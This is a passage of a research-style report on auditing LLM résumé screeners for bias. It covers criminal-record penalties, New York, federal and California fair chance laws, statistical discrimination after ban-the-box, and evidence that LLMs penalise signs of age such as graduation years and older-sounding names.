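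The test should also vary the offence, because surveys that Pager cites found that employers object more to violent and property crimes than to drug crimes. A useful set would be convictions for drugs, theft and assault, and an arrest for disorderly conduct that led to no conviction. Each could be one, five or fifteen years old. An applicant with an adult conviction from fifteen years ago must be at least in their mid-thirties, so all versions should give the same age. Otherwise, the test would measure the effect of age as well as that of the record.

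The kind of job also matters. A theft conviction is more relevant to an accounts clerk than to a gardener, so a penalty that appears only in jobs that involve money would be easier to defend than one that appears in every job. Cullen and colleagues found that employers were more willing to accept workers with records for jobs that didn't involve high-value goods. The test should therefore include jobs with and without access to money, and with and without customer contact.

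The model should judge each application by itself, because asking it to choose between two can create differences that have nothing to do with the applicants. *Beyond the Name* examined 41,717 paired comparisons and found that the standard forced-choice format produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination but was caused by the order and format of the options, not real bias. Pager, Western and Bonikowski note that a human employer who must choose between two equally qualified people may similarly break the tie on a minor detail. They counted callbacks partly for this reason, since employers interview an average of six to eight people for each entry-level opening.

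Some employers rank applicants in batches, so a tester may want to study forced choices. In that case, each pair should appear in both orders, and a tie should be one of the allowed answers.

### How many pairs the test needs

The size of the test depends on the smallest penalty worth detecting. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the applicant without a record advances, and c the share in which only the applicant with a record does. With n pairs, the result to expect from McNemar's test is about

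χ² = (n(b − c) − 1)² / (n(b + c))

If the tester chose n so that the expected result was exactly 3.84, the threshold for significance, the actual result would fall below it by chance about half the time. Detecting a real penalty in four tests out of five requires an expected result of about 7.85.

The tester also has to guess how often the model will favour the applicant with the record (c), whether by chance or not. The table uses 6% for c, about half the share of pairs in which GPT-oss-120b gave different decisions when only the names differed.

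| Penalty to detect | b | c | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points (White testers, Milwaukee) | 23% | 6% | about 90 |
| 9 points (White testers, New York) | 15% | 6% | about 225 |
| 4 points (minor arrest, Minnesota) | 10% | 6% | about 835 |
| 1 point | 7% | 6% | about 10,400 |

Each pair takes two calls to the model, so testing for a penalty like the one White testers faced in Milwaukee would take only about 180 calls. Testing whether the record hurts Black applicants more takes a larger sample. In New York, the conviction penalty was 9 points for White testers and 15 for Black testers. Detecting that 6-point difference would take about 980 postings with all four versions of the application, more than four times as many as detecting the 9-point White penalty alone.

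The same odds ratio can correspond to a different percentage-point penalty from one model to another. The odds ratio for White testers in Milwaukee was 0.40. At that ratio, a criminal record would lower the advancement rate by about 7 points for a model that advances 13% of applicants with clean records, and by about 11 points for a model that advances 91%. A few hundred pairs should be enough to detect either penalty.

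Four kinds of record at three dates, plus a version without a record, make 13 versions of each application. Using both White and Black names brings this to 26 applications per posting, or about 21,700 calls per model for 835 postings. That is less than half the number of calls Gao and colleagues made to each of their models. But the design involves 24 comparisons between an applicant with a record and the same applicant without one, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant. A stricter threshold to allow for this would raise the number of postings needed to about 1,600.

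The tester would also have to repeat some of the calls to find out how often the model gives different answers for the same application. Running all 21,700 applications 20 times would take more than 430,000 calls, so it would be cheaper to repeat a random sample. If the repeated runs disagree much more often than expected, c is higher than 6% and the test needs more pairs.

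## Ban-the-box laws and automated screening

Ban-the-box laws, also called fair chance laws, are named for the box on an application form that people tick if they have a criminal record. They make employers postpone the question so that they look at an applicant's skills before they learn about a conviction. Most American states have such a law, though many cover only public employers. The strictest laws postpone the question until after a job offer. An LLM screener works near the start of hiring, so under a strict law it screens applicants before the employer is allowed to consider a criminal record.

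Economists have also found signs that when ban-the-box laws keep employers from seeing who has a criminal record, some guess from race instead.

### New York City's Fair Chance Act

New York City added the Fair Chance Act to its Human Rights Law in October 2015. The Act covers most employers with at least four employees. The NYC Commission on Human Rights' 2022 *Legal Enforcement Guidance on the Fair Chance Act* is the fullest official account of the law and includes amendments from 2021. On October 7, 2026, the commission gave final notice of new rules under the Act, according to the law firm Littler's *New York City Commission on Human Rights Adopts Final Rules*. Rules bind employers more firmly than guidance does, so employers should check the 2022 guidance against the new rules.

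In New York City, an employer may not ask about criminal history, search for it or mention it in a job advertisement before making an offer. An advertisement can't say "background check required" or even promise to consider records in line with the Fair Chance Act. City rules have also barred employers from using a standard form in several places if it asks about criminal records, even if a note tells New York applicants to skip the question. A national employer therefore can't keep "Can you pass a criminal background check?" as a knockout question for its New York City jobs.

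The employer must assess everything else, including references, before making a conditional offer. It may then withdraw the offer only because of the criminal background check, a medical exam that disability law permits, or information that it could not reasonably have known earlier. Because of this order, someone who loses an offer after a background check can guess why, unlike someone whom a screener rejects on the first day.

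After the offer, the employer may ask about convictions and pending cases. It may never ask about or act on what the commission calls non-convictions, such as dismissed charges, acquittals, sealed convictions and convictions for petty violations such as disorderly conduct. A New York employer could not ask about or act on the arrest that Uggen and colleagues tested in Minnesota at any stage of hiring.

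An employer may withdraw the offer over a conviction only if the offence is directly related to the job, or if hiring the person would create an unreasonable risk to property or people. The employer must weigh nine factors from state law to decide. The table applies them to Sam, a hypothetical 29-year-old who stole a car at 23 and now has a conditional offer for an accounts clerk job.

| Factor | Sam's case |
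|---|---|
| State policy of encouraging the employment of people with convictions | Favours hiring in every case |
| Duties of the job | Entering invoices and preparing payments to suppliers |
| Bearing of the offence on those duties | Theft is dishonest, but Sam did not steal from an employer or falsify accounts |
| Time since the offence | Six years |
| Age at the time of the offence | 23 |
| Seriousness | One felony, no violence |
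| Evidence of rehabilitation or good conduct | Four years as a cashier, with a good reference |
| Employer's interest in protecting property and people | Real, but a manager approves every payment |
| Official certificate of relief or good conduct | Sam has one, so the employer must presume rehabilitation |

Employers must start by assuming that an applicant's criminal record poses no risk, then show how the relevant factors combine to create one. For example, an employer might offer a job paying suppliers to someone who was convicted of car theft six years ago and has since kept a clean record as a cashier. Even if the employer finds a direct relationship between the theft and the job, it must consider whether the time passed and the clean record have reduced the concern. It would probably struggle to justify withdrawing the offer. For pending cases, employers use a similar list of factors,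 in which being 25 or younger at the time of the alleged offence counts in the applicant's favour.

If the employer still wants to withdraw, it must give Sam a copy of everything it relied on to find the record, with the date and time it obtained each item, and a written analysis of the factors. Sam has at least five business days after receiving both to reply, and the employer may not permanently fill the job in the meantime. The analysis must be specific. For example, the employer can't just write that it "considered the time elapsed". It must state how many years or months have passed and explain how it reached its conclusion.

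Sam may use the reply to correct the record itself. The commission calls errors in background checks remarkably common and cites a Legal Action Center review of about 3,500 New York criminal records, at least 30% of which contained a mistake. If Sam finds a mistake, the employer has to redo its analysis with the corrected information.

An applicant can complain to the commission within one year or sue in state court within three. The Human Rights Law allows civil penalties of up to $125,000, or $250,000 for wilful or malicious violations, as well as damages. Some jobs are exempt, including police posts and jobs for which another law requires a criminal check.

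### Federal law and California

The federal counterpart is the Fair Chance to Compete for Jobs Act of 2019, which took effect in December 2021. It bars federal agencies, and contractors hiring for work under a federal contract, from asking about criminal history before a conditional offer. Some jobs are exempt, such as those that involve classified information. The Act doesn't require contractors to weigh anything like New York's nine factors.

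Guidance from the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, used to fill part of that gap. In 2012 the agency warned employers that rejecting everyone with a criminal record could violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. According to JustLeadershipUSA (2026), an organisation led by formerly incarcerated people, the EEOC asked employers to consider what the offence was, how long ago it happened and whether it matters for the job. The legal basis was disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it excludes one racial group much more than another without good reason, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

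The EEOC voted on October 28, 2026 to rescind this guidance, effective immediately. Employers don't have to give up lawful practices they adopted because of it. The vote followed a Justice Department opinion in June, which concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. According to the opinion, employers can use criminal background checks if they are reasonable, useful or serve a valid business purpose. Someone who challenges a check must prove that it caused the unequal outcome and identify an alternative that works as well and produces less inequality.

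Neither step repealed Title VII, and state and city fair chance laws still apply. JustLeadershipUSA points out that applicants can still sue for disparate impact. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders have made the same point. They also warned that the Justice Department's position appears designed to let employers use screening tools, including AI, that they haven't checked against the needs of the job. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring algorithms is also no longer on the agency's website.

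If an LLM screener in a state without a fair chance law rejects everyone who mentions a conviction, federal agencies are now unlikely to object unless the employer intended to discriminate by race. A rejected applicant could sue but would first have to find out that the model had used the record.

California's Fair Chance Act resembles New York's. Since 2018, employers with five or more employees have had to wait until they make a conditional offer to consider an applicant's criminal history. Before rejecting an applicant over a conviction, they must assess it individually and give the applicant notice and time to respond. State regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply California's ban on employment discrimination to software that makes hiring decisions or helps people make them, and require employers to keep data from such systems for four years. Those records could show an applicant's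 lawyer what information the screener received and how it scored the applicant. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit by race and sex, which would not measure the effect of a conviction.

### How New York's rules apply to an LLM screener

The 2022 guidance describes how people handle criminal records. An employer clearly may not seek or consider a record before the conditional offer, but it is less clear when an LLM's output counts as considering one.

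The simplest case is a résumé that lists a job in a prison workshop. An employer may lawfully ask for résumés and isn't liable for receiving this one. The commission expects the employer to continue the hiring process and not examine the information until after deciding whether to make an offer. Employers that make a good-faith effort to exclude the information are not liable.

A recruiter who sees a criminal record on a résumé can try to disregard it. Once an LLM has received the résumé, its score may reflect the record even if its explanation doesn't. The employer could tell the model in its prompt to ignore criminal history, but models don't always follow such instructions. A court or the commission might accept the instruction as a good-faith effort, though I know of no ruling that settles this.

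It is safer to remove the line that reveals a criminal record before the model scores the résumé. The NYC Commission on Human Rights describes a similar arrangement for background reports that mix criminal and other information. The employer may keep the criminal part where decision makers can't reach it until after the offer, but must prove that they had no access to it. By analogy, a separate program could strip out the prison job and the parole officer's name and pass on the rest. The disadvantage for the applicant is that deleting the prison job leaves an unexplained gap.

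If an applicant mentions a conviction in a recorded or automated interview, the employer should say that it will consider the record only after a conditional offer, then change the subject. An AI interviewer that asks a follow-up question, such as what the conviction was for, would go against the commission's guidance.

Whether an employer may search the web for an applicant depends on the purpose of the search. Employers may search an applicant's name to verify qualifications, but they may not add words such as "arrest", "mugshot" or "prison", or visit sites that publish arrest information, in order to find a record. An LLM with a search tool writes its own queries. If it adds "criminal record" to an applicant's name, the search is of a forbidden kind, but the employer could argue that it never had that purpose. Blocking those words and sites in the search tool and logging queries would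 be a stronger defence than explaining afterwards that the model chose the search terms. A permitted search can still return a mugshot page, and the employer would then have to keep that page from affecting the applicant's score.

The hardest case is a model that infers a prison sentence from an employment gap like Dana's. The commission defines criminal history as records of convictions, arrests and pending cases, and Dana has none, so a literal reading would leave the model's mistaken guess outside the Act. But rejecting people for a suspected conviction arguably defeats the Act's purpose, and courts must interpret the city's Human Rights Law liberally. Ordinary discrimination law would apply if the model penalised the same gap more in Black applicants than in White ones. An employer may ask Dana about the gap, but not to find out about a prison sentence.

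After making a conditional offer, an employer could lawfully have an LLM draft an analysis of the background report. The nine factors include the time since the offence, not since the arrest or conviction, so a model that calculates it from the court date in the report would get it wrong. A fluent paragraph on each factor also doesn't prove that anyone weighed them, and the commission does not accept a pro forma review.

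A supplier could also be liable. According to the commission, a background check company that advises employers to reject applicants based on a list of excluded convictions would be aiding discrimination, because nobody assesses each applicant individually. The same reasoning seems to cover a software supplier whose model applies such a list, though that is an inference from the guidance.

### Callbacks after employers removed the box

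When employers can't see criminal records, they may resort to statistical discrimination. Agan and Starr (2018) tested this in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* by sending about 15,000 fictitious online applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after fair chance laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name and whether he had a felony conviction.

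When application forms asked about criminal records, applicants without one got 63% more callbacks than applicants with one. Pager had also found a large penalty for a conviction in her in-person study. But the racial gap in callbacks widened after employers removed the question. Before the laws, White applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants. Afterward, they got 43% more.

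Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated beliefs about how many Black applicants have convictions. A rough calculation supports the word "exaggerated". Suppose an employer calls back a share c₀ of applicants without a record and c₁ of those with one. If it can't see records and believes that a share p of a group has one, it might call back

c = (1 − p) × c₀ + p × c₁

of that group. Let c₀ be 13% and c₁ be 8%, which matches the 63% difference. To widen the racial gap from 7% to 43%, the employer would have to cut Black applicants' callbacks by about a quarter relative to White applicants', from 13% to 9.7%. If it suspected no White applicant at all, it would have to believe that about two thirds of the Black applicants had a conviction. Any suspicion of White applicants would push that share higher. Beliefs that extreme may be only part of the explanation, and some employers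 may simply have found it easier to act on prejudice once they lacked a stated clean record.

Responding to early versions of this research, Maurice Emsellem and Beth Avery of the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for fair chance laws, argued that the problem is racism in hiring, not the ban. They called for enforcing discrimination law and adding protections rather than bringing back the box. Their objection is about the remedy and doesn't challenge the callback result. The experiment also didn't measure who was eventually hired, and it covered only young men applying for low-skilled jobs.

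In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) studied the laws' effect on employment using the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Because places adopted their laws at different times, they could compare changes in young Black men's employment after a law took effect with changes for similar men in places that had not adopted one. They found that the laws reduced the employment of young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%.

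This estimate has held up less well than the callback result. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. After the corrections, Current Population Survey data still produced a similar estimate, but data from the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain the difference, so the employment loss may be real, but the evidence for it depends on which survey is used.

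Studies of people with convictions also disagree about whether the laws help. Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws made people with convictions more likely to work in the public sector, with no sign of discrimination against young minority men. Evan Rose found that Seattle's law had almost no effect on the jobs or earnings of people with records, possibly because employers who do not want to hire them can still run a check later. But by then the applicant has a conditional offer, and in New York an employer that withdraws it must give a written explanation, which the applicant can contest.

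### Whether an LLM could make the same guess

An LLM could discriminate as Agan and Starr describe if it can infer which group an applicant belongs to and scores the groups differently. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested for both using résumés without names. Their setting was Singapore, where about 74% of people are Chinese, 13.5% Malay and 9% Indian.

The researchers took 100 real job descriptions and had an LLM write one neutral résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé by adding a short section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These details hinted at the candidate's gender (male or female) and ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). A Malay version might mention volunteering at a mosque, and a male version might mention building computers. Qualifications and experience stayed the same in all 41 versions.

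All 18 models recovered the hidden traits well, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender. Human volunteers did similarly well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender, so removing names would not hide these traits from a recruiter either.

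Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity in a test with one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The F1 score for ethnicity was still about 0.97 when languages were the only added detail left, and fell to 0.13 when the researchers removed them too. They always removed languages last, so the test doesn't show that removing only languages would hide ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque or temple could still reveal an applicant's background. Gender predictions depended on several weaker clues, mainly activities and hobbies.

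To measure the effect on hiring, Tan and colleagues had each model score every résumé from 1 to 100, then counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for the job. If the models treated the groups equally, every version would tie for the top score. The average group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs, and the groups that did so most and least often were about 6 percentage points apart. If the groups were spread evenly around the average, the lowest group would reach the top about 0.8 times as often as the highest. Chinese men ranked highest on average and Malay women lowest.

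In a separate test, the models chose between a résumé with added details and the neutral one, or called a tie. Chinese men again did best and Indian applicants worst, with a gap of about 6 points, as before. Asking the models to explain their choice first did not reliably reduce the gap. The average gap rose slightly in both tests, but the increase could be due to chance.

The models may have produced these gaps by favoring certain details, without inferring an applicant's ethnicity and acting on it. Robotics clubs can suggest technical skill, and Mandarin could be useful in a mostly Chinese country even if an advertisement doesn't ask for it. But Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a language and found a similar ranking in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, so job relevance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. They deliberately chose stereotypical details,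 so real résumés may give weaker clues.

The study did not involve criminal records, and its groups are not the ones that matter most in the American debate. Hofmann and colleagues found that models linked African American English with crime, so some models have the association that statistical discrimination would need. Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence against a large effect. They gave models names but no information on convictions, as with an employer after the ban. GPT-oss-120b showed almost no racial gap on average, and even GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was far smaller in relative terms than the 43% difference among human employers.

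That test did not include a comparison in which the model was told that the applicant had no convictions, which repeating Agan and Starr's design would require. The tester would give the model each pair of Black and White candidates twice, once with a form stating that the applicant has no convictions and once with a form that omits the question. If the racial gap is 1 point with the statement and 5 points without it, withholding the information accounts for the other 4 points. If the gap is the same both times, the model is not inferring a criminal record from race, and the gap has some other cause.

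## Signs of age: graduation years, long careers and older names

Most résumés show roughly how old the applicant is, even if the employer doesn't ask for a date of birth. Human employers discriminate against older applicants, and the evidence is strongest for older women. LLM results are mixed. Ten recent models all chose older applicants less often than younger ones with the same job title and skills. ChatGPT gave older applicants slightly higher scores, but in that test they also tended to have more experience.

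### How human employers treat older applicants

In *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2015, final version 2019), Neumark, Burn and Button ran a correspondence test of age discrimination with more than 40,000 applications to American employers. They found strong evidence of discrimination against older women, especially those near retirement age, but considerably less against older men after correcting for problems that may have distorted earlier experiments.

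Researchers who test for age bias in hiring must decide how much experience to put on an older applicant's résumé. According to *Prime Years, Hidden Bias* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), some gave older and younger applicants equal experience by filling the extra years with an employment gap or work in another field. But an employer might reject a 64-year-old with eight years of relevant experience because the career looks odd, not because of age. Other researchers, including Neumark and colleagues, used experience in line with age. That is more realistic, but the résumés then differ in both age and experience, and a long career can offset a penalty for age. Neumark and colleagues also gave older applicants a wider range of job histories, including moves to "bridge jobs", the less demanding work that some people take before they retire.

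Another problem is that careers diverge over time, so 60-year-olds may differ more from one another than 30-year-olds do in ways a résumé doesn't show. An employer looking for someone exceptional might then take a chance on an older applicant, which would hide some of the discrimination.

Experiments that compare people decades apart in age can't show when the penalty begins. To find out, Yu and colleagues studied 14 million real applications to about 450,000 jobs on Liepin, a Chinese recruitment site, between 2018 and 2021. One of the researchers works for the company. Recruiters there first see a card with the applicant's name, gender, age, location, education, years of experience, job title and current employer, and can click through to the full résumé. The researchers had nearly all the same information, so they could compare applicants for the same job who were one year apart in age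 and otherwise similar.

Between the ages of 31 and 50, each extra year made recruiters 1.47% less likely to open the résumé. If they did open it, each extra year made them a further 1.66% less likely to shortlist or save the applicant, which the researchers counted as a callback. Some birthdays cost more than others. Recruiters were 3.2% less likely to open the résumé of a 40-year-old than that of a similar 39-year-old, and 4.7% less likely at 50 than at 49. Over the 20 years from 30 to 50, the average yearly penalties add up to a callback ratio of about

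0.9853²⁰ × 0.9834²⁰ = 0.74 × 0.72 = 0.53

A 50-year-old would get about half the callbacks of an otherwise identical 30-year-old. Real 50-year-olds usually have more experience, which may offset part of the loss. But even without any adjustment for experience, recruiters were less likely to open a 38-year-old's résumé than a 25-year-old's.

In a further check, Yu and colleagues compared the same person's results shortly before and after the age on the card went up by one, and the results were consistent with the main finding. They conclude that most of the penalty is plain dislike of older applicants, because one extra year of age is almost no guide to ability. But the larger drops at 40 and 50 could also mean that recruiters group people by decade of age and judge them by that group's reputation, which would be statistical discrimination.

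The penalty began earlier for women, but at most ages it was about the same size for both sexes. It was larger in jobs that required less education or experience and in jobs without management duties. China still allows employers to state age limits in advertisements. The researchers left out the 3.5% of advertisements that did so, but recruiters there may feel freer to act on age than American recruiters.

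### What reveals age without a birth date

If a résumé lists a degree from 1996, an LLM reading it in 2026 can estimate that the applicant is about 52, because most people graduate at about 22. The estimate is too low for people who studied late. Someone who earned a first degree at 40 in 2020 would seem to be 28, unless the résumé also listed jobs from the 1990s.

Deleting the graduation year does little to hide an applicant's age if the work history starts in 1997. Dana could list only the past ten years, but a senior title at the start of that period would suggest an earlier career. Kristal and colleagues tested a format that gives years of experience instead of dates, but a reader can still add up the years and see a long career.

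A long career can also hurt an applicant when nobody is trying to guess their age. Yu and colleagues mention an American case over an advertisement that asked for three to seven years of experience and no more. An LLM that followed such a posting would mark down almost everyone over 40 and would cite only the job requirements in its explanation.

Skills can also suggest an applicant's age, as when a résumé lists software few people have learned since the 1990s, although an employer may have a fair reason to prefer current skills. First names are a weaker clue, though some were popular only for a decade or two. An LLM may have learned to associate those names with certain kinds of people and jobs, so a name could affect the score even if the model never estimates an age. Any of these details could also change the vector that an embedding model produces. Unlike the rule that iTutorGroup allegedly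 used, an LLM screener does not need a birth date to treat applicants differently by age.

### Ten models and a graduation year

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested the graduation year on its own. The researchers used data on American job postings and online career profiles to generate vacancies and applicants in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Each prompt gave the model a vacancy and two applicants and asked which applicant to interview. Each short profile listed a name, one job title, a degree, a school, the graduation year and a few skills.

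The researchers then rewrote one of the two profiles in eight versions, one for each combination of a typically Black or White name, a male or female name, and an apparent age of 22–35 or 45–58. They ran each version 20 times, switching the applicants' order halfway through to cancel out order effects. With ten vacancies per occupation, this took 121,600 calls per model.

The researchers tested ten open models from ten developers, all released in 2025 or later. They tested each model in its base form, which has only learned to predict text, and in its post-trained form, which has had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers. Employers would normally use the post-trained form. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose résumés that suggested an older applicant than résumés that suggested a younger one.

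| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | 6 | 13 |
| Granite 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Olmo 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Moonlight | 0 | 5 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Ernie 4.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Falcon H1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3 | 1 |

All ten post-trained models penalized the older versions of the applicants, and none of these results is likely to be due to chance. The average penalty was about 5.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the base models. If the models chose the rewritten applicant about half the time overall, a 5.7-point penalty corresponds to a callback ratio of about 0.89. For GLM 4, the ratio would be about 0.77.

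Post-training increased the age penalty in eight of the ten models. Olmo's developer publishes copies of the model from several points in its training, so Bone and colleagues could see when its penalty grew. It doubled, from 5 to 10 points, during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and later stages barely changed it. Supervised fine-tuning also brought the biggest improvement in Olmo's ability to choose the applicant whose skills and job title fitted the vacancy, so a developer couldn't simply skip that stage to avoid the increase. These stage-by-stage results come from a single model, and the researchers did not identify which examples caused the larger penalty.

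Most of the post-trained models slightly favoured women, and several slightly favoured Black applicants. An audit limited to race and sex would not have found the age penalty.

The short profiles probably make the penalty look larger than it would be with full résumés. They show a job title but no work history, so a 55-year-old "senior project engineer" gets no credit for 25 more years of work than a 30-year-old with the same title, and may even appear to have stalled. The human experiments had a similar problem with equal experience. The models were also small enough to run on one graphics processor, and a larger commercial model might behave differently.

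### Applicants whom almost every model turns down

Bone and colleagues also counted the applicants who were "systemically excluded", meaning that at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the runs. If each model were equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the others, about 1% of applicants would be systemically excluded (11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of model preferences).

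Nearly all the post-trained models turned down the same 17.3% of applicants, while nearly all the base models turned down the same 5.6%. Most of the increase came from better judgment. Post-trained models agreed much more often on which applicant suited the job, so more of the weaker applicants were turned down by nearly all of them. That can't explain the difference between age groups, because the older and younger versions of a profile had the same title, degree and skills. Nearly all the post-trained models turned down 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones.

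These percentages poorly predict how many people will get no interviews. Each applicant faced the same rival in all ten models, so someone paired with a much stronger candidate lost ten times, whereas a real job seeker faces different rivals at each employer. The pymetrics records don't have this problem, but they contain no results by age.

The percentages also depend heavily on the prompt. When Bone and colleagues asked the models to rate one applicant at a time from 1 to 10, post-training lowered the ratings of older applicants by only 0.075 points relative to younger ones. Yet with this prompt, the post-trained models excluded between 47% and 55% of each group. The order of the groups is more reliable, because age was again the main difference between them.

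### Older-sounding names

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, tested whether a first name alone can affect an LLM's choice. They used 117 American names that people in an earlier survey had associated with someone under 30, such as Cayden, or over 45, such as Donald. The 30 jobs were either ones where half of all workers are under 30, such as cashier and waiter, or ones where half are over 45, such as chief executive and facilities manager.

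Each prompt named two candidates of the same race and gender, stated that they had identical qualifications and experience, and told the model to pick one. All six models (GPT-4o and five small open models) tended to choose the older-sounding name for jobs with an older workforce. Five of them chose the younger-sounding name for most of the jobs with a young workforce. The sixth, a small DeepSeek model, preferred older-sounding names for every kind of job.

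The models seemed to respond to how old a name sounds rather than to its bearers' actual age. The pattern weakened when the researchers grouped the names by their bearers' average age in birth records. For names whose sound and true age didn't match, the models preferred the younger group in all kinds of jobs.

When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma 2 wrote that it recommended Donald over Hunter for chief executive because the name Donald suggested an older generation with more experience and authority. GPT-4o chose Jayvon over Leroy for a fast-food job and wrote that Jayvon was more common in customer service. These explanations may not reflect how the models chose, but they show stereotypes the models can produce when asked.

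The effect would probably be much smaller in real screening. The prompt contained no résumé and didn't allow a tie, so the model had almost nothing but the names to go on. A stated graduation year would also be much stronger evidence of age than a name. But if the pattern carries over, it would hurt older people most when they apply for bridge jobs. A 62-year-old former manager seeking part-time work as a cashier, for example, would be applying for the kind of job in which most of these models preferred a younger name.

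### ChatGPT as résumé writer and judge

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write and score résumés in June 2024. They asked it for a résumé 20 times for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. The names were split evenly between men and women and matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest.

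In ChatGPT's 34,560 résumés, women were on average 1.6 years younger than men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, so ChatGPT did not get this pattern from the workforce. The researchers found the same pattern in about 1.4 million online images and videos and in the associations of nine older language models, which suggests that it came from the internet text used in training.

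Given these averages, a woman who lets a chatbot fill in the details of her résumé may get a draft that undersells her. The averages also matter to testers, because résumés an LLM writes separately for men and women may differ in experience, the kind of distortion Yashwant and colleagues warned about.

The researchers then had the same model score each résumé from 1 to 100, and older applicants scored higher. After controlling for occupation and name, each extra year of age was associated with about 0.04 more points, or less than one point over 20 years. Scores rose more with age for men than for women, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men, although Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* opens by reporting that ChatGPT ranked women as less qualified.

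Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* reports that older men got the highest ratings even when their résumés came from the same initial information as women's. However, that information was only the request given to ChatGPT, which then wrote a different résumé each time. Older applicants' résumés usually contained more jobs and more experience, so this was not a paired test, and the higher scores may reflect experience rather than age. Differences of a point or less can still matter, because most scores were between about 85 and 100, and an employer who interviews only the top few would often be choosing between near ties.

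### Asking ChatGPT whom to hire

In *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, Blackham (2026), a law professor at the University of Melbourne, describes posing as a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asking ChatGPT which age group to hire. ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 30 and also mentioned those aged 30 to 45, but no one older. Some months later, the same question produced the range "30s–50s".

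Two answers that disagree are weak evidence about any particular age limit. The question also encouraged a stereotyped answer by asking for an age group, which screening prompts normally don't do. As with Guey and colleagues' statements about employment gaps, a model's answer doesn't show how it would score a résumé.

Blackham also found that ChatGPT offered to write a job advertisement and used phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective" in its draft. Yu and colleagues cite research by Firoozi and others in which applicants began to avoid advertisements with ageist wording from about age 35. An employer could therefore lose older applicants because of an LLM's wording, and a test of its résumé screener would not detect the loss.

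HR professionals' attitudes toward older applicants are not much better. Blackham cites a 2025 survey by the Australian HR Institute in which 18% of respondents were not open to hiring anyone aged 65 or over.

### Why the results point in different directions

Most of the conflict between *Monocultural Biases* and the ChatGPT scores would disappear if models reward experience and penalize age. Suppose a model's score for an otherwise identical applicant is

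score = a × years of experience − b × age + a constant

and that a is 0.10 and b is 0.06. In the ChatGPT test, experience rose with age. If the two rise together, 20 more years add 20 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 0.8 points, about what Guilbeault and colleagues found. In Bone and colleagues' test the profile showed no extra experience, so 20 more years would cost 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 points. The same model could produce both results. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has estimated a and b for one model.

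A tester could estimate the effects of age and experience separately with three versions of each résumé. One would describe a 30-year-old with eight years of experience, another a 55-year-old with the same eight years, and the last a 55-year-old with 33. Comparing the first two would show the effect of age alone, and comparing the last two the effect of experience. The difference between the first and last would show the combined effect for a typical older applicant. If age hurts applicants and experience helps them, those who are old for their experience would do worst, including career changers, late graduates and parents who returned to work after many years.

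Sex could also change the result. Neumark and colleagues found a larger penalty for older women, and GPT-4o mini gave women less credit for age. A study that reported only an average across both sexes could miss either effect. Bone and colleagues looked for an extra penalty on older women. They found no sign of one in eight of the ten post-trained models, and a penalty of only one or two points in the other two.

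The kind of job matters as well. The six models in the name test preferred older-sounding names for senior posts and mostly younger-sounding ones for junior posts, so a test that used only executive jobs would suggest that LLMs favour older people. Bone and colleagues used only occupations that usually require a degree. The age penalty could be larger in jobs that don't, if LLMs resemble the Chinese recruiters, who penalized age more in jobs that required less education.

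### Human recruiters and LLMs compared

The graduation-year test is the closest to a correspondence test, and like the human study, it found a penalty for older applicants. Its average callback ratio of 0.89 is a smaller penalty than the 0.53 estimated for Chinese recruiters comparing 50-year-old with 30-year-old applicants, even though its older and younger résumés were about 23 years apart on average. But the two ratios are hard to compare, because a model that must choose one of two applicants picks half of them, while the recruiters followed up on only about 8% of applications.

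GPT-4o mini's scores were closer to the human pattern on sex than the ten open models' scores were. In a separate experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, a group of Americans gave lower ideal hiring ages for occupations they associated with women. ChatGPT's preference for older men and younger women is similar to these participants' answers.

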